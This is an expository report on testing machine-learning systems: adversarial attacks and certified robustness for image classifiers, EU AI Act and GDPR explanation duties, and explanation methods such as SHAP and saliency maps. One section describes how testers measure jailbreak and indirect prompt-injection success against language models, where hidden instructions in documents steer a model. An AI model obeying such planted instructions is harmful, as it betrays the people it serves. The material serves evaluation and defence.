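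These failures also have a human cause. Developers who have spent months building a defence have to spend the last weeks trying to break it, and if an attack fails because of a programming mistake, the result looks the same as if the defence had worked.

The testing rules that Carlini and colleagues drew up address both problems. The main ones are:

- State the attacker's goal, knowledge and abilities, and assume that the attacker knows how the defence works. Only something easy to replace, like a password or a fresh random number, may stay secret.
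- Attack the whole system, including any software that processes the input first.
- Use several different kinds of attack, at least one of them without gradients.
- Check that doubling the number of steps doesn't make the attack more successful.
- Report accuracy on unaltered inputs as well.
- Publish the code and the trained model so that others can try.

Some results show that the test has gone wrong. With no limit on the alteration, an attack should always succeed, because the attacker could replace the whole image. An attack that searches in many steps should succeed more often than one that takes a single step, and an attacker who can see the model's parameters should succeed more often than one who can't. Athalye and colleagues treat results that break these patterns as signs of obfuscated gradients. An auditor can look for such results in a supplier's report without running any attack.

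Carlini and colleagues warn against treating their list as sufficient. Researchers disagree about how far testing can be automated. Tramèr and colleagues argue that adaptive attacks can't be automated, while RobustBench's maintainers think a standard test is accurate for most models, provided that the leaderboard restricts entries. They discourage defences that involve randomness or an optimisation loop, because these tend to make gradients harder to use without adding much robustness.

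The leaderboard's entries give some support to each side. For most models, nobody has found an attack that does noticeably better than AutoAttack. But the MeanSparse method, which would have ranked first with 75.28%, fell to 73.10% under an attack adapted to it, and another model fell from 71.28% to 64.20%. An auditor could reasonably use AutoAttack as a minimum, as Croce and Hein describe it, and pay a specialist to attack any unusual component.

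### Certified robustness

NIST's taxonomy names three kinds of defence against evasion that have remained effective: adversarial training, randomised smoothing and formal verification. Randomised smoothing and formal verification offer proofs of robustness. Formal verification analyses the network itself and works only on models much smaller than those in practical use. Randomised smoothing treats the model as a black box, so it works on models of any size.

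Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the standard result. The system makes many copies of an input, adds random noise to every pixel of each copy, classifies all the copies and returns the most common answer. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. If there are two classes and the winning one has probability *p*, no alteration with an ℓ2 size below *R* can change the answer:

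*R* = σ × Φ⁻¹(*p*)

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. For *p* = 0.9 it is about 1.28, so with σ = 0.5 the radius is about 0.64.

The proof considers the worst model that is consistent with what the tester knows. An alteration moves the centre of the cloud of noisy copies. Among all models that label 90% of the original cloud "urgent", the one that loses the most "urgent" votes has a straight boundary at right angles to the movement. For that model, an alteration of size *d* lowers the vote from *p* to Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*) − *d*/σ), where Φ converts standard deviations into a probability. With *d* = 0.5, the vote falls from 90% to about 61%, so "urgent" still wins. At *d* = 0.64, it reaches 50%. Any real model does at least as well as this one. With more than two classes, the leading class is guaranteed to win for any alteration smaller than (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(*p*₁)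 − Φ⁻¹(*p*₂)), where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the vote shares of the two leading classes.

Nobody can compute *p* exactly for a neural network, so the tester estimates it from a sample and uses a lower confidence bound, which limits the radius that can be certified. Suppose the tester accepts a 0.1% risk that the certificate is wrong, and all the noisy copies get the same label. With σ = 0.5, the largest radius the tester can certify is about 1.2 with 1,000 copies and about 1.9 with 100,000. At a hundredth of a second per copy, running 100,000 copies would take nearly 17 minutes for one X-ray.

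*LipNeXt* (2026), which presents a rival method whose guarantees are certain rather than probable, treats even a 0.1% risk as too high for security-critical uses. That risk is hardly the main concern for the X-ray classifier, which misses more than one in ten urgent cases even without an attacker. The time certification takes is a more serious objection, although a hospital could certify a sample of images during testing instead of every image in use.

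A certificate covers one input and one way of measuring change. It doesn't guarantee that the answer is right, or anything about the next patient's image. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and certifies at a given radius. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues reached 49% at a radius of 0.5 and 12% at a radius of 3.

The radius also allows only a small change per pixel. Spread evenly over a million pixels, an ℓ2 change of 0.64 alters each pixel by 0.064% of the brightness range. The hospital employee's allowance of 2% per pixel corresponds to a radius of 20, about 31 times larger. Cohen and colleagues point out that larger images remain recognisable under stronger noise, so σ can rise with resolution, but the hospital would have to show that its classifier could handle that much noise. Other researchers have extended smoothing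 to other norms and to geometric changes such as rotation. Each extension produces a separate certificate, and none covers the software around the model. *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* (2025) states the general conclusion in its title.

Proofs and attacks are most informative together, because a proof gives a lower limit on robust accuracy and an attack gives an upper limit. RobustBench lists a small network with a proven robust accuracy of 32.24% on CIFAR-10 and 32.64% under AutoAttack, so the true figure is known to within 0.4 percentage points. But this network classifies only 44.73% of unaltered images correctly. For the model at the top of the leaderboard, the upper limit is 73.71%, and nobody has published a useful lower limit.

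### Whether robustness costs accuracy

Robust models usually do worse than undefended ones on ordinary inputs. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 robust models from RobustBench with undefended models on four benchmarks. Depending on the benchmark, the robust models' accuracy averaged 3.5 to 17.5 percentage points below that of an undefended model of the same or a similar design, and 7.7 to 29.5 points below that of the best undefended model of any design. The first comparison is a fairer measure of the accuracy lost to adversarial training, because the second also includes the effects of differences in model size and training data.

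One explanation is that some useful patterns are fragile. Suppose a faint texture in the lung helps a classifier recognise early disease, but a 2% change in brightness can erase or imitate it. A model that must withstand such changes has to ignore the texture, so it will miss some patients whom an ordinary model would catch. If this causes the loss of accuracy, no training method can avoid it without narrowing the threat model.

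The loss may instead reflect the limits of present models and data. People can read an X-ray correctly with or without a 2% change, so a classifier that is both accurate and robust must be possible, at least for the cases people get right. Mądry and colleagues found that robust models need much more capacity than ordinary ones, which suggests that some of the early losses came from using networks that were too small. The gap has since narrowed as developers have used larger networks and more training images, including hundreds of millions of synthetic ones. In Goodfellow and colleagues' experiment, adversarial training reduced the error rate on unaltered digits from 0.94% to 0.84%. Two of Bunzel's 186 models beat their matched baselines, each by about 0.4 points.

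These exceptions are too small to settle the dispute. Handwritten digits are an easy task, and for ImageNet, Bunzel took the baselines from an older training recipe when a newer one was available, which probably makes the robust models look better by comparison. The gap also narrowed partly because the best undefended CIFAR-10 models had passed 99% by 2019 and had almost no room to improve. It is still unclear whether the loss of accuracy could ever disappear, but a buyer today should expect some.

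How much accuracy is worth giving up for robustness depends on how often attacks happen. Suppose a hospital sees 2,000 urgent X-rays a year, and adversarial training lowers the share its classifier catches by four percentage points, so it misses 80 more. If the hospital expects someone to tamper with five images a year, restricting who can edit stored images is a better choice. A company that filters malicious software faces attackers every day and could reasonably choose adversarial training.

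### Attack success rates for language models

For a language model, the attacker usually wants forbidden output rather than a wrong label, and no norm measures how much two sentences differ in meaning. Testers therefore report an attack success rate, the share of attacks that get the model to do something it should refuse. NIST's taxonomy separates direct attacks, which the user types in, from indirect ones, in which the attacker hides instructions in a document or web page that the model later reads. A lender that uses a language model to read applicants' letters needs to test for indirect attacks, because applicants don't type prompts into the model themselves.

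An attack's success rate depends heavily on how many attempts the attacker gets. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is about 10% within ten attempts and 63% within a hundred. If a tester makes 100 such attempts at each of 100 forbidden requests, one supplier could report a 1% success rate per attempt and another a 63% success rate per request from the same results.

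A tester can't calculate the second figure from the first, because real attempts are not independent. A model might never produce the forbidden output for 90 of the 100 requests, but produce it one time in ten for the others. The attacker's success rate against this model is also 1% per attempt, but after 100 attempts at each request, the attacker has obtained only about ten of the 100 forbidden outputs, not 63. Testers can tell these two models apart only by making repeated attempts.

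An attacker's skill and knowledge matter as much as persistence. A fixed list of attack prompts, like the 200 that Paul and Nandy sent to their financial chatbot, measures resistance only to those prompts. A developer can train the model to refuse them all and still leave it vulnerable to someone who rewords them after each refusal. Adaptive attacks exposed the same weakness in image classifiers.

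Safeguards generally make attacks harder but do not rule them out. *Towards Assuring EU AI Act Compliance and Adversarial Robustness of LLMs* (Bueno Momcilovic, Buesser and colleagues, 2024) noted that simple attacks still tended to succeed despite providers' safeguards. Two years later, *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* concluded that no defence yet combines provable guarantees, practical robustness and scalability for models that handle both text and images. Bueno Momcilovic and colleagues propose that providers keep a structured argument linking each legal duty to the defences that meet it and the evidence for them, and revise it whenever someone discovers a new attack. People still have to write these arguments by hand, and the researchers had not yet tested the framework experimentally.

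A usable acceptance criterion for the lender's model would have to state how much effort the attacker makes. It might require that an attacker who knows how the safeguards work, and has 100 attempts at each of 200 forbidden actions, succeeds on no more than 2% of the actions. Even if the attacker never succeeded, the 95% upper confidence bound on the success rate would be about 1.5%, and it would apply only to attackers of similar skill. The lender should also limit how many harmless letters the model may refuse to process, since a model that refused everything would have an attack success rate of zero.

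## What the rules require of an explanation

A lender can measure how often attacks on its systems succeed. Measuring how well it explained a loan rejection is harder, because whether an explanation is good depends on who receives it and what they need it for.

### Four overlapping terms

Suppose the credit scorer is a scorecard that adds points for income and years in the current job, subtracts points for debts, and approves anyone who scores above 60. A loan officer can recalculate any score by hand. Machine-learning researchers often call such a model *interpretable*, meaning that people can follow its workings directly. If the lender replaces the scorecard with a neural network, nobody can follow the calculation, but a second program can produce a list of reasons for each score. The system is then *explainable* but not interpretable. NIST defines both words differently, as do Levene and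 colleagues.

*Transparency* is about what the lender discloses. A lender that keeps its scorecard secret has an interpretable model but isn't transparent to applicants. A lender that published every parameter of its neural network would be very open, but applicants would learn nothing useful.

These demands are based on the ethical principle of *explicability*, from the 2019 European guidelines. Kowald and colleagues derive a single requirement from it that covers both how understandable a system is and whether anyone provides information to explain its decisions. An auditor should check the two separately, because the secret scorecard would pass the first check and fail the second.

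### Who needs an explanation

Suppose the scorer treats an empty "years in current job" box as zero. An applicant who has worked for the same employer for 12 years leaves the box blank. The lender rejects her, and four people might want to know why.

| Person | Purpose | A useful explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | To find and fix the fault | The scorer reads every empty box as zero |
| Loan officer | To decide whether to overrule the score | A short time in the job lowered this score most, so a payslip is worth checking |
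| Applicant | To correct or contest the decision | The lender recorded zero years in her job, and with 12 it would have approved her |
| Auditor | To judge whether the lender meets its duties | How many applicants the fault affected, and whether they received true explanations |

Articles 13 and 14 of the AI Act concern the deployer, which is the organisation that uses a system, and its staff. Article 86 of the Act and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's law on personal data, give rights to the applicant. No article gives developers a right to an explanation, although they could hardly make a system robust without understanding its faults.

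Regulators have their own powers to demand information. Under Article 75a, which the European Union added in July 2026, the Commission's AI Office can order companies to provide "access to, and explanations relating to, their AI systems". This power covers only systems the AI Office supervises, such as those built into very large online platforms. A national authority would normally supervise a bank's credit-scoring system.

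### What a supplier must tell the deployer

The 2026 amendments left Articles 13 and 14 unchanged, as the marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. Article 13 requires a high-risk system to be transparent enough for deployers to "interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". The supplier must also provide instructions that cover the system's purpose, tested accuracy and robustness, foreseeable risks and, when appropriate, performance for particular groups of people.

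A lender could read the duty narrowly or broadly. On the narrow reading, its staff need to know what an output means, for example that a score of 0.62 is an estimated 62% chance of repayment. On the broad reading, they also need to know why a particular applicant scored 0.62. Article 13 gives some support to the narrow reading because it lists information that helps deployers "interpret" an output separately from information "relevant to explain" it. The item on explaining concerns what the system can do and applies only "where applicable", so a supplier whose scorer gives no reasons could argue that it has nothing to describe.

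This ambiguity is a practical problem because Article 9 requires suppliers to test high-risk systems against metrics and thresholds set in advance. The tests must cover compliance with all the requirements in the same section of the Act, including Articles 13 and 14. A supplier therefore needs measures of both transparency and accuracy, but the Act provides neither.

### What the person in charge must be able to do

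Article 14, on human oversight, requires the supplier to design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. These people must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough thought.

Under Article 14, the purpose of an explanation is to help someone decide when to overrule the system. The article does not require a reason for every output, and it mentions "interpretation tools and methods" only as an example of something to take into account.

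A lender could test whether they serve that purpose. Suppose loan officers review 200 past applications, and the scorer's recommendation was wrong in 40 of them. Without explanations, the officers overrule 16 of the 40 wrong recommendations and 16 of the 160 right ones. With explanations, they overrule 10 wrong ones and 4 right ones. Correct final decisions rise from 160 to 166 because the officers overrule fewer right recommendations, but they also miss six more of the scorer's mistakes. A test report should therefore give both the share of wrong recommendations that officers overrule and the share of right ones.

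Buscemi and colleagues list seven methods for checking human agency and oversight. All seven are controls, such as confirming that an operator can take over at any time, and none measures whether operators take over when they should.

### The Dun & Bradstreet case

Under Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR, people can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) explained what this means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* in February 2025.

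A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer known as CK, relying on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria that found her uncreditworthy. When CK asked for an explanation, Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". Yet the information it sent her, including a score, suggested that her credit was very good.

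In 2019, an Austrian court ruled that the company had failed to explain the logic or to justify withholding it. But the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that CK had already received enough information. She sued again. An expert appointed by the Vienna court wanted the company to disclose CK's data, the formula and the value it had given her for each factor. The expert also wanted a list of scores produced by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the answer. The Vienna court asked the CJEU what the law required.

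The CJEU held that people have a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. A company can't meet this duty simply by sending a complex formula, such as an algorithm, or by describing every step in detail, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. A model's complexity doesn't excuse the company from explaining it either. According to the CJEU's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the person must be able to understand which of their data the company used and how.

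The word "actually" rules out an explanation that is easy to understand but false. If the assessment behind the refusal differed from the result that Dun & Bradstreet sent CK, the company has to explain the difference.

The CJEU also suggested that national courts could find it sufficient for the company to tell the person how far a change in their data would have led to a different result. For example, a lender might write, "We would have approved your application if your debts had been €4,000 lower." An auditor can check this claim by lowering the debts in the stored application by €4,000 and rerunning the scorer, which requires only black-box access.

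Such a statement can be true and still leave out what the applicant most needs to know. Suppose any one of three changes would have led to approval: lower debts, two more years in the job or a different postcode. If the letter mentions only the debts, the applicant won't learn that a different postcode would also have led to approval, which may be her best ground for contesting the decision. A list of the data used would show that her postcode was included, but not how much it affected the outcome.

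The applicant with the blank box also needs to see what the lender recorded about her. The CJEU pointed out that a different part of Article 15(1) gives her the right to check her own data, so she can request it along with the explanation.

The CJEU ruled that a company that considers the information a trade secret must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. The company doesn't have to disclose everything to the person, but it can't refuse automatically either. The CJEU therefore ruled out an Austrian provision that generally denied access whenever it would reveal a trade secret. The procedure may be slow. *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access*, a law firm's commentary published on Mondaq, predicts more work for authorities and further questions about when and how companies should consult them.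 But an authority that has the formula can check whether the company's explanation is true, which the customer usually can't do.

### What Article 86 adds

The GDPR right to an explanation covers decisions based solely on automated processing, which the CJEU has interpreted broadly. In an earlier ruling on the German credit agency SCHUFA, it held that a score can itself be an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it, according to Mondaq's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*. But if a loan officer treats the score as one consideration among several, the applicant may have no such right.

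Article 86 of the AI Act helps fill this gap by covering decisions taken "on the basis of the output" of a high-risk system, even if a person makes the final choice. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the affected person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can then ask for an explanation of the AI system's role and "the main elements of the decision taken", according to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making*.

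Article 86 requires the deployer, here the lender, to provide this explanation, whereas in the Austrian case the duty fell on the company that calculated the score. The lender may have bought the scorer and know little about how it works. It then depends on what the supplier disclosed under Article 13, so a narrow reading of that article would leave the lender with little to tell the applicant.

Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. According to an opinion article from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms and society, its practical effect may be limited because the GDPR overshadows it and it covers only high-risk systems. Article 86 is restricted to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include credit scoring, and it excludes critical infrastructure. A patient could use Article 86 to ask about the X-ray classifier only if the classifier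 also counts as an emergency triage system, which the annex lists separately from medical devices.

It isn't clear whether applicants can use the right yet. The Austrian social affairs ministry's *Enlightenment 4.0 Consumer manual* (Sozialministerium, 2025) gives the starting date as 2 August 2026. The 2026 amendments did not postpone Article 86 but did postpone the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. A lender could therefore argue that no credit scorer is legally high-risk until December 2027. The grace period for systems already on the market could give the lender even more time.

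### NIST's principles and the technical standards

Phillips, Hahn and colleagues set out NIST's approach in *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021):

- **Explanation:** the system provides evidence or reasons for its outputs or processes.
- **Meaningful:** the intended recipients can understand the explanation.
- **Explanation accuracy:** the explanation correctly reflects why the system produced the output, or how it works.
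- **Knowledge limits:** the system operates only under the conditions it was designed for, and only when it is confident enough in its output.

The principles are voluntary, but they help identify what went wrong in the Austrian case. Dun & Bradstreet gave CK some explanation, but the Austrian court found that it didn't enable her to understand how the company had reached her score, so it was not meaningful. The mismatch between the favourable information and the actual assessment also suggests that the explanation was inaccurate.

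Meaningfulness and accuracy can conflict. If a scorer combines 30 figures, an applicant can understand three reasons but not a full account of how all 30 interact. The lender has to leave things out, and the principles don't limit how much.

The knowledge-limits principle concerns the system's behaviour more than its explanations. If someone sends the X-ray classifier a picture of a knee, it should decline to classify the image. Confidently labelling the image "routine" would be wrong, even with a clear explanation.

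Technical standards provide little further help in deciding whether an explanation is good enough. ISO/IEC TS 6254 (2025), an international technical specification, describes what different groups want from explanations and which methods might suit them. The specification is useful for choosing a method, but it doesn't set a level that an explanation must reach.

Part 2 of the European *AI trustworthiness framework*, which StandICT.eu lists as "Transparency", is still in development. Part 1 covers logging, and CEN's May 2026 draft defines traceability under the Act as the ability to reconstruct how a system was functioning from its logs. An authority or the supplier should be able to verify that the system was the version placed on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. Such logs could show an auditor that version 3.2 of the credit scorer produced a score on 4 March, but they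 wouldn't necessarily show why the score was low.

### Turning the duties into questions

The table turns the main duties into questions about the credit scorer and shows whether current tests can answer them.

| Source of the duty | Question to check | Can a test answer it? |
|---|---|---|
| Article 13, instructions | Do the instructions include the required accuracy figures, limits and risks? | Yes, by reading them |
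| Article 13, interpreting output | Can loan officers correctly state what a score of 0.62 means? | Yes, by asking them |
| Article 14, overruling | Can an officer reverse a recommendation? | Yes, by trying it |
| Article 14, automation bias | Do officers overrule wrong recommendations more often than right ones? | Partly, since they may be more careful during a trial |
| GDPR, data used | Does the letter list all the personal data the scorer used? | Yes, by comparing it with the input record |
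| GDPR, effect of a change | Does changing the data as described change the result? | Yes, by running the scorer again |
| GDPR, principles "actually applied"; NIST, explanation accuracy | Do the stated reasons match what the model computed? | Yes for a scorecard; **no conclusive test** for a complex model |
| GDPR, ability to contest | Can applicants use the letter to find a planted error? | Partly, in a trial with volunteers |
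| Article 86, role of the AI system | How much did the score influence this decision? | **No**, if a person made the decision |
| NIST, knowledge limits | Does the scorer decline unsuitable applications? | Partly, for the kinds the tester tries |

A loan officer who has seen a score can't reliably say what she would have decided without it. The lender could hide the scores for a random sample of applications and measure how much decisions change on average, but this wouldn't show whether the score changed the decision for a particular applicant. If officers instead recorded a provisional decision before seeing the score, the lender would have some evidence for each applicant, although the work would take longer.

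The question of whether the model's stated reasons reflect what it computed is more serious, because the GDPR right depends on the answer. Buscemi and colleagues' checks don't answer it. One is whether the system provides understandable explanations using a recognised technique, and another is whether its visual tools highlight relevant parts of the input. A system could pass both with explanations that look sensible but don't match the model's computation. Researchers have devised indirect tests of whether they match, known as faithfulness tests, but none is conclusive for a complex model.

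### Whether to require interpretable models

Some researchers would avoid the problem by choosing simpler models. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin makes the best-known case for this in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019). A "black box" is a model that people can't follow because it is too complex or because its owner keeps it secret.

Rudin argues that a separate explanation of a black box can't be completely faithful. If it reproduced the model's calculations perfectly, it would be equivalent to the model, and nobody would need the black box. A simpler explanation must therefore be wrong in some cases. If it matches the model's decisions for 90% of applicants, it is wrong for at least one in ten, and those applicants can't tell.

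She also disputes the common belief that interpretable models have to be less accurate, particularly when the data consist of meaningful items such as income and age. In one of her examples, a short list of rules based on age, sex and previous offences predicted rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to assess the risk of reoffending.

Rudin proposes that nobody should use a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model performs equally well. A milder version would require companies that sell black boxes to report how accurate interpretable alternatives are. An auditor could check this by testing both kinds of model on the same data.

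A simple type of model can still be hard to follow. Lipton (2016) pointed out in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that a very long list of rules or a deep decision tree may be less transparent than a compact neural network. A requirement for interpretable models would therefore need a limit on size, or a test of whether people can work out the model's output themselves.

People may also fail to benefit from a model they can follow. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues asked volunteers to estimate apartment prices with a model's help. Those who saw a simple model's workings were better at predicting its output but worse at noticing when it made a large mistake, possibly because they had too much information to take in. This casts doubt on the idea that interpretability automatically improves oversight under Article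 14. It matters less for the GDPR, where the question is whether the lender's explanation is true and an applicant can understand it.

The philosopher Alex John London objects to giving interpretability priority over accuracy in medicine. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), he notes that doctors prescribed aspirin for decades without knowing how it worked, because they had evidence that it was effective. On this view, a hospital should ask for careful trials of the X-ray classifier before asking for reasons for its outputs.

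Rudin's case is much stronger for the credit scorer than for the X-ray classifier. The scorer's inputs are meaningful, and applicants have a right to a true explanation, which a scorecard lets the lender give exactly. If a neural network predicted defaults only slightly better, the lender would need a good reason to use a model that is harder to explain. An interpretable image model is harder to build because a single pixel of an X-ray means nothing by itself. Researchers have designed networks that show similar patches from training images to justify a decision, but a radiologist may still not know which features made the patches count as similar. If the simpler classifier missed more collapsed lungs, patients would be harmed, and a radiologist reads every image anyway.

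## How explanations are computed and tested

Most programs that explain a neural network's decisions divide the output score among the parts of the input, measure how sensitive the output is to each part, or search for a change to the input that would reverse the decision. These methods compute different things, so two of them can give different explanations of the same decision without either being wrong.

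### Dividing the score among the inputs

Game theorists use Shapley values to divide a group's winnings among its members. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) applies the idea to models under the name SHAP, treating the input fields as the members and the model's score as the winnings. The result is a feature attribution, an explanation that gives each part of the input a share of the output.

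A field's share is the average change in the expected score when the program learns that field, taken over every order in which it could learn the fields:

φ(*i*) = sum over *S* of [ |*S*|! × (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*) ]

Here *n* is the number of fields, *S* is any group of fields that leaves out *i*, and *v*(*S*) is the program's expected score given only the values of the fields in *S*. The fraction is the proportion of orderings of the fields in which exactly the fields in *S* come before *i*.

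Suppose a credit scorer uses only two fields, income and debt, and approves anyone who scores at least 0.5. One applicant scores 0.6. Her expected score is 0.3 given neither field, 0.5 given only her income and 0.2 given only her debt.

| Order | Change from income | Change from debt |
|---|---|---|
| Income first | 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2 | 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1 |
| Debt first | 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4 | 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1 |
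| Average (Shapley value) | 0.3 | 0 |

Income gets 0.3, the whole gap between her score and the average. Debt gets 0 because learning it raises the expected score in one order and lowers it by the same amount in the other.

A loan officer could be wrong to conclude that the applicant's debt made no difference. Suppose one applicant in five has a high income, and half of the applicants at each income level have an existing loan. The scorer gives high earners 0.6 with a loan and 0.4 without one, perhaps because repaying a loan is evidence of reliability. It gives low earners 0.1 with a loan and 0.4 without one. These figures produce the expected scores above for a high earner with a loan. Without the loan, the applicant would have scored 0.4 and the lender would have rejected her.

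The shares also depend on the comparison group. A program can't leave a field blank, so it represents an unknown income by filling in other applicants' incomes. If those incomes come only from high earners, the same applicant's income gets a share of 0 and her debt gets 0.1. An attribution therefore means little unless the report names the comparison group.

The main argument for Shapley values is a uniqueness proof. *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022) explains that among methods that give each feature a share and add the shares up, only Shapley values have three properties together: the shares add up to the output, a missing feature gets nothing, and a feature's share never falls when a change to the model makes that feature count for more. The proof shows that the division is consistent, but it does not show that the shares tell an applicant what she should change.

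Exact calculation is also slow, because a scorer with 30 fields has more than a billion possible groups of known fields. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) reviews faster methods, including sampling some of the groups, fitting a weighted linear formula (KernelSHAP) and exploiting the structure of a particular kind of model. KernelSHAP's usual form treats the fields as independent, so it may use the model's scores for impossible applicants that developers rarely test, such as a 19-year-old with 25 years in her current job.

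LIME, a related method, makes many altered copies of one application and scores them all. It then fits a simple linear formula to the results, giving the most weight to the copies closest to the original. The formula's coefficients serve as the shares.

### Measuring sensitivity with gradients

An attacker uses the gradient of a model's error to decide how to shift each pixel. An explanation program can instead compute the gradient of the "urgent" score, which shows how sensitive the score is to each pixel. It usually displays the result as a saliency map, a heat map laid over the X-ray.

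The plain gradient misses features whose effect has levelled off. Suppose the score for an image equals twice the brightness of one patch, up to a maximum of 1. If the patch has a brightness of 0.8, making it slightly brighter does not change the score, so its gradient is zero. The saliency map leaves the patch blank even though it produced the whole score.

Integrated gradients, one of the methods that Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, describe, address this by starting from a baseline, often a black image, and brightening it gradually into the real one:

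share of a pixel = (its value − its baseline value) × (average gradient along the way)

The gradient for the patch is 2 until the brightness reaches 0.5, which is 62.5% of the way to 0.8, and zero after that. The average gradient is therefore 1.25, and multiplying it by the brightness of 0.8 gives the patch the full score of 1.

A black baseline causes a new problem because a completely black pixel doesn't differ from it, so the pixel's share is always zero. On a chest X-ray, air is dark, and a collapsed lung shows up partly as a dark area outside the lung. A map with a black baseline could therefore leave out much of what a radiologist would look for.

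Other variants are meant to make the maps easier to read. SmoothGrad averages the maps for many noisy copies of the image. Grad-CAM uses the network's last image-processing layer, which gives a coarser map of larger regions. Guided backpropagation discards negative values as it works backward through the network, and its maps look particularly crisp.

### Searching for a change that reverses the decision

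A counterfactual explanation describes an altered input that would have led to a different decision. To find one, a program looks for the altered application *x*′ that is closest to the real application *x* and still passes:

minimise distance(*x*, *x*′), subject to score(*x*′) ≥ cut-off

In the two-field example, a low earner with a loan scores 0.1. Paying off the loan would raise the score to 0.4, still too low for approval, but a high income would raise it to 0.6. The lender can truthfully write that it would have approved the application if the income had been high.

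With more fields, the developer has to decide what "closest" means. Suppose applicants' debts typically vary by €8,000 and their time in a job by five years. If the developer divides each change by that variation, owing €4,000 less counts as 0.5 and two more years in the job counts as 0.4, so the program would report the two extra years. A different scale could make the reduction in debt the smaller change. Developers often also exclude fields that a person can't change, such as age. This makes sense for advice on how to qualify, but it hides the fields that an applicant who suspects discrimination would most want to know about. A lender that issues many precise counterfactuals reveals where its cut-off lies.

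Rerunning a credit-scoring model with the suggested change shows whether a counterfactual explanation is true, but only for that version of the model. If the lender retrains the model during the year an applicant spends reducing her debt, the explanation may no longer hold.

Counterfactual explanations work better for application forms than for images. Searching for the smallest change that reverses an X-ray classifier's output is the same as searching for an adversarial example, and it usually finds a faint pattern across the whole image that means nothing to a radiologist. A developer has to restrict the search to realistic X-rays, which requires a second model whose errors affect the explanation.

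### Deleting the parts ranked as important

If an explanation ranks the inputs correctly, deleting the highest-ranked ones should change the output most. Suppose a tester blanks out the 10% of pixels that a heat map ranks highest, and the average "urgent" score falls from 0.9 to 0.4, while blanking out a random 10% lowers it only to 0.8. The larger drop indicates that the highest-ranked pixels affect the score more than most pixels do.

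The size of the drop is harder to interpret. An X-ray full of small black squares is unlike anything in the training data, so the squares themselves may lower the score, regardless of what they cover. The tester can fill the gaps with blurred tissue instead, but this may change the ranking of explanation methods. Retraining the model on images with gaps would remove the mismatch with the training data, but the tester would then be examining a different model from the one the hospital uses.

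Deletion can also count against a correct explanation. The high earner's debt has a Shapley value of 0, but hiding it from the scorer lowers her expected score from 0.6 to 0.5. The results differ because the deletion test measures the effect of hiding one field while keeping the rest, while the Shapley value averages the field's effect over every order in which the fields can be revealed.

Software packages such as Quantus calculate many measures of explanation quality automatically. Forster and colleagues point out that developers built such packages largely without reference to regulation, so it is unclear how well they suit compliance checks. A supplier can also choose among dozens of measures and report the one that favours its product, as it can with accuracy metrics.

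### Randomising the model

Adebayo and colleagues devised a test of explanations that doesn't require knowing the correct one. The tester replaces a trained model's parameters, which store what it learned, with random numbers. If the explanation hardly changes, it can't have depended on what the model learned.

"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" tested explanation methods on several image networks, including Inception v3, which classifies photographs. The test randomised a network's layers one after another, starting with the layer nearest the output, and measured how similar each new saliency map was to the original. Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed, because their maps changed substantially. Maps from guided backpropagation, alone or combined with Grad-CAM, stayed almost the same even when every layer was random.

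In one example using integrated gradients, the ranking of pixels from most negative to most positive lost all relation to the original almost immediately as the researchers randomised the model's layers. The outline of a bird was still visible after many layers had been randomised, however, because the method multiplies the gradient by the image. A person looking at the map could easily have taken it for a sensible explanation.

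In another experiment, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels, so that a picture of a 0 might carry the label "7". The networks memorised more than 95% of these labels but did no better than chance on new images. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of the digit. The methods that failed also produced maps that looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without a trained model.

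*Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) notes that some of the methods that failed had done well on other measures of quality. A good score on one test is therefore weak evidence of how a method will do on another.

Later work partly confirmed and partly disputed the results. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) again found that methods using unmodified gradients respond to randomisation. But *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the outcome depends on the images. In ordinary photographs, the main object is often the only thing to highlight, so even a random network's map may pick it out. The researchers made images containing two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and trained one network to name the digit and another the shape. Both plain gradients and guided backpropagation highlighted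 the object that determined the label.

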